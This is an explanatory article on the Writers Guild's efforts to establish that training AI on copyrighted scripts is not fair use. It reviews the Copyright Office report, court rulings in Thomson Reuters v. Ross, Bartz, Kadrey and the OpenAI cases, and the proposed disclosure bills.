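The guild says training an AI model on copyrighted work without permission is not fair use. It can rarely sue to prove this, so it has filed comments with the US Copyright Office, endorsed bills in Congress and joined amicus briefs, in which people or groups outside a lawsuit try to inform the court's decision.

Two weeks into the 2023 strike, August told the Copyright Office that the union had proposed barring the studios from training AI programs on scripts covered by the MBA to create derivative works (*AI and Copyright*, 2023). The studios rejected the proposal and, he said, refused to engage on AI at all. Even if they had agreed, the ban would have applied only to companies that had signed the contract. OpenAI and Meta have no contract with the guild, so the guild needs copyright law to stop them.

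The WGAE and the WGAW filed a joint comment in the Copyright Office's inquiry into AI in October 2023, shortly after the strike. Hundreds of members also sent comments through a form the union provided. The WGAW counts more than 400 of them and the WGAE more than 500.

### The Copyright Office's report

The inquiry led to a long report on training, which the Copyright Office released in a pre-publication version on 9 May 2025. The next day, the Trump administration fired the head of the office, Shira Perlmutter. In its *Statement on the Firing of Shira Perlmutter* (2025), the Writers Guild of America East demanded her reinstatement. It argued that the executive branch had no authority to dismiss her because she worked for the legislative branch. It also contrasted the report with the financial interests of Elon Musk and Sam Altman, whom it described as Trump allies who wanted to "freely steal"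 copyrighted works.

The guild said it agreed with the report that companies go beyond fair use when they train "through unauthorized access to copyrighted materials". The report is more cautious and describes many uses of copyrighted works in training as likely to be transformative, meaning that they have a new purpose or character. Whether they are fair depends on which works a company used, where it got them, what the model is for and how the company controls the output. According to the report, a model for research or analysis is unlikely to produce substitutes for the works it was trained on.

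The guild quoted the phrase "goes beyond established fair use boundaries" from a sentence about a narrower case. That sentence describes commercial use of huge numbers of works to produce expressive content that competes with them in existing markets, especially when a company obtained the works illegally. The guild mentioned the illegal access, which the report treats as an aggravating factor, but left out the competition, which is harder to prove. It also omitted the report's recommendation to let the licensing market develop without government intervention for now.

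Perlmutter sued to keep her job. A divided appeals court let her return to work in September 2025 while the case continued, and the government asked the Supreme Court to intervene. In January 2026 the justices put off a decision until they had ruled on two other disputes about the president's power to fire officials. The outcome of her case doesn't affect the report, which isn't binding on judges.

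### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The guild's first amicus brief on AI training was in a case about legal research. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database of court decisions whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in each decision. To build a competing search tool, a start-up called Ross Intelligence trained its software on memos that a contractor had prepared using the headnotes. The tool directed users to passages in judicial opinions and did not write anything new.

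In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled that Ross had infringed 2,243 headnotes and that its copying was not fair use, according to the ABA Journal. He had taken a different view in 2023 and said he had since come to a better understanding. According to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, he decided two of the four fair use factors for Ross, the nature of the work and the amount taken. The other two, the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market, favoured Thomson Reuters and carried more weight.

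On 26 November 2025, the WGAE joined the WGAW, SAG-AFTRA, the AI Coalition for Data Integrity and others in a brief supporting that decision. On its AI page, the WGAE describes the decision too broadly, as a ruling that training AI on copyrighted material without consent is not fair use. Bibas pointed out that the case did not involve generative AI.

The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld his ruling on 29 September 2026. This was the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. The judges treated the case as "no more than an ordinary copyright case", as Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*. They held that the headnotes were creative enough for copyright protection, and that Ross had used them for a very similar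 purpose while aiming to compete directly with Westlaw.

Part of this is useful to screenwriters. Ross had asked the court to protect the internal use of headnotes to train a tool that produced only non-infringing results, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, but it lost. A company whose chatbot never reproduces a script is therefore not automatically protected, at least in the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands. It also helps screenwriters that scripts are much more creative than headnotes.

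The obvious difference is that Ross competed more directly with its source than the big AI companies do with theirs, as Jahner (2026) noted in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* before the ruling. A lawyer could use Ross's tool instead of Westlaw, but a general chatbot is no substitute for watching an episode of *Law & Order*.

Authors Alliance, an authors' group that favours broad fair use, argued in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court had misapplied the merger doctrine. Under that doctrine, copyright doesn't protect wording if there are only a few ways to express the idea. The objection is serious for one-sentence statements of law, but it would rarely matter for dialogue, because there are many ways to write a courtroom scene.

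### Bartz and Kadrey

The first major rulings on generative AI came in June 2025 from two federal judges in northern California, and AI companies won most of what they wanted. In Bartz v. Anthropic, three authors sued Anthropic over books it had collected to train its Claude models. The company had bought and scanned printed books and downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books and scanning the purchased copies were fair use, but that downloading pirated copies to keep in a permanent library was not.

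Alsup thought that training a model to write new text was about as transformative as a use could be. He compared the authors' worry about a flood of competing books to a complaint that schools teach children to write well. But the authors had not alleged that Claude gave users copies of their work, so the ruling leaves open how a court would treat a model that did.

After the piracy ruling, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books. *Training on Trial* (2026) counts the deal among the largest settlements. It resolved claims about past conduct but did not license future training or cover scripts. Subtitle files might support a similar claim, since the people who upload them usually don't have permission, but the studios would normally have to bring it.

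Two days after Alsup's decision, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in Kadrey v. Meta. Thirteen authors had sued because Meta had downloaded their books from pirate libraries to train its Llama models. Chhabria agreed that the training was highly transformative, but he put more weight on market harm. The authors argued that Llama could reproduce parts of their books and that they had lost the chance to sell Meta a licence.

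Both arguments failed. Llama could not produce more than about 50 words from any of the books. Chhabria rejected the argument about lost licence fees as circular. An owner always loses the fee for the use in dispute, so counting that loss would defeat every fair use defence.

Chhabria thought authors could often win with a different argument, market dilution. Under this theory, a model harms authors by making it easy to produce so many competing works that human writers sell less, even if none of the new works copies an old one. The thirteen authors suing Meta had barely raised this argument and had no meaningful evidence for it. Meta won because they made the wrong arguments, Belanger reported in *Book authors made the wrong arguments in Meta AI training case* (2025). The ruling applied only to those thirteen authors, and Chhabria said that training without permission would be illegal in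 many circumstances.

The guild can therefore cite Kadrey even though the authors who sued lost the case. Bartz is less useful to it, because Alsup's reasoning would let a company train on a lawfully obtained script regardless of the effect on screenwriters.

### The case against OpenAI

The next big ruling will probably come from Judge Sidney Stein in New York, who is handling about a dozen lawsuits by authors and news organisations against OpenAI and Microsoft, including those filed by the Authors Guild and The New York Times in 2023. Both sides have asked Stein for summary judgment, which would decide all or part of the case without a trial.

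The WGAE and the WGAW joined SAG-AFTRA and the American Federation of Musicians in a brief dated 29 October 2026. The unions told Stein that unlicensed training also harms "the countless professionals behind the work", according to Phillips in *Entertainment Unions Step Into OpenAI Copyright Infringement Case*. They accused OpenAI of taking the work of middle- and working-class people to develop its technology. The next day, the two writers' guilds joined a second brief with the AI Coalition for Data Integrity and others, according to the WGAW's AI page. Stein accepted 56 amicus briefs in all, according to Hendrix (2026) in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*.

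OpenAI's main argument is that it uses books to learn statistical patterns of language, which copyright does not protect. In its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), OpenAI says that at most 0.00007% of ChatGPT conversation logs, or seven in ten million, reproduced text from the plaintiffs' books, usually a few dozen words. At a billion conversations a day, that rate would mean up to 700 reproductions daily, but excerpts of that length would be a poor substitute for reading a novel.

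In the news cases, OpenAI counted 24 verbatim reproductions in ChatGPT's output across 20 million chats, while the publishers counted 10.8 million articles copied, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. OpenAI's count is good evidence that ChatGPT rarely replaces a particular book or article by reciting it, but it doesn't measure whether new AI-written work reduces demand for human writing.

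The authors say that it does. According to the Authors Guild (2026), they told Stein about a "torrent of AI-generated books" since the release of ChatGPT. They also quoted OpenAI's head of model writing quality, who had described his research mission as getting GPT models to write the last two books of *A Song of Ice and Fire* by George R.R. Martin, one of the plaintiffs. A model that finished Martin's series would compete with him far more directly than one that wrote other fantasy novels.

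OpenAI replies that copyright does not protect authors from competition by new, non-infringing works. Authors Alliance agrees and worries that a rule against dilution would spread beyond AI, because a legal rule "does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it" (quoted in Kang, 2026, *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*). A novelist who learned from other people's thrillers and then outsold them would also have diluted their market. AI differs in scale, and Stein would have to decide whether that should matter.

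Dilution is also an awkward theory for screenwriters. If a studio uses a chatbot to draft an episode that it would once have hired someone to write, the writer loses the job, but the studio's existing programmes may sell as well as before. Fair use analysis considers the market for the copyrighted work, not the market for the writer's labour. To fit the law, the unions' complaint about lost livelihoods needs something more, such as evidence that cheap AI-written films take viewers away from existing ones.

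### Piracy and licensing in the OpenAI case

OpenAI trained GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 partly on books from Library Genesis, a pirate library. The company argues that downloading them was part of a single transformative use. If Stein follows Alsup and considers the downloads separately, OpenAI could win on training and still owe the authors a lot of money. Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, supports OpenAI on this point and treats the source of the books as part of the market harm question. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, says that knowingly using pirated material should weigh heavily against fair use.

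The other major dispute is about licensing. Stein has to follow the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, and its precedents help both sides. In 2015 it allowed Google to scan millions of books for a search tool that showed short extracts. But in 1994 it counted lost licence fees against Texaco, whose researchers had photocopied journal articles, because companies could readily buy licences for such copying. Chhabria's objection about circular reasoning is therefore weaker in New York if the plaintiffs can show that a workable market for training licences exists.

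Sag argues that it does not, because deals that buy access to material or avoid a lawsuit don't establish a broader market, and licensing at the scale of the internet is impossible. The Copyright Alliance says robust markets already exist. Both could be right about different kinds of work. Nobody can negotiate with the author of every forum post, but a few studios own a large share of American film and television scripts, and an AI company could bargain with them fairly easily. The screenwriters would then depend on their contract, which guarantees them a discussion about payment but doesn't guarantee that they will be paid.

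The federal government has sided with OpenAI. In September 2026 the Justice Department told Stein that the public benefits of training far outweigh any competitive harm, according to ABC News' *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case* (2026). It also said that paid licensing would put American AI companies at a disadvantage, according to Albanese's *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief* (2026). The department wants courts to judge training separately from what a model shows to the public, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*. Stein does not have to follow the filing. Fischer and Flynn (2026) reported in *Scoop* that it surprised key agencies.

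The two sides finished their written arguments in November, and as of the 24th the court had not scheduled a hearing, according to the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026). If Stein finds that important facts are in dispute, those issues will go to trial. Whoever loses is likely to appeal, so writers may wait years for a final answer.

### Two bills about finding out

Writers often can't tell whether a company has trained on their work. Screenwriters learned about the subtitle data set from a magazine article. The WGAE has endorsed two federal bills that would make such training easier to discover.

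The Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act, which Cullen supported in April 2024, would require a company to send the Copyright Office a summary of the copyrighted works in its training data at least 30 days before releasing a model. Companies would also have to file for models already on the market. The office would publish the notices in a database, and a company that failed to file would face a penalty of at least $5,000. The minimum would not deter OpenAI, so the penalty's effect on it would depend on how much more the government could and would charge. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

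The TRAIN Act, from Senator Peter Welch of Vermont, would instead let a rights holder demand records from a particular company. WGA East describes the procedure:

1. A rights holder believes in good faith that a company copied their work into an AI model.
2. The rights holder uses a subpoena, a legally enforceable demand, to get the company's training records.
3. If the company does not comply, the rights holder gains a rebuttable presumption that it copied the work.

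Under a rebuttable presumption, a court would assume the copying happened unless the company proved otherwise. Normally the person suing has to prove that it did. The presumption would not settle whether the copying was illegal, so a company that ignored the subpoena could still argue fair use.

WGA East says the bill would cover people with separated rights. The creator of a 60-episode drama could therefore demand training records without waiting for the studio, but the staff writer of episode 40 would still have to rely on the studio. The disclosure bill would be better for that writer in one respect, because anyone could read the public database.

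AI companies have reasonable objections to both ideas. Copyright automatically covers almost everything people write, including emails and restaurant reviews, and no register lists it all, so a complete inventory of the copyrighted works in a large data set would be nearly impossible to produce. Companies also treat the contents of their training data as a trade secret, and a small developer might struggle to answer thousands of subpoenas.

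These objections apply more strongly to an exhaustive list than to a useful summary. A company could disclose that it had used OpenSubtitles without naming every file, and it could search its data for a particular programme when a writer asked. It would still lose some secrecy and probably attract more lawsuits, but avoiding lawsuits is not a good reason to keep writers from learning what it copied.

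Neither bill would require consent or payment. Welch introduced the TRAIN Act in November 2024 and again in July 2025. If it doesn't become law before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it a third time.
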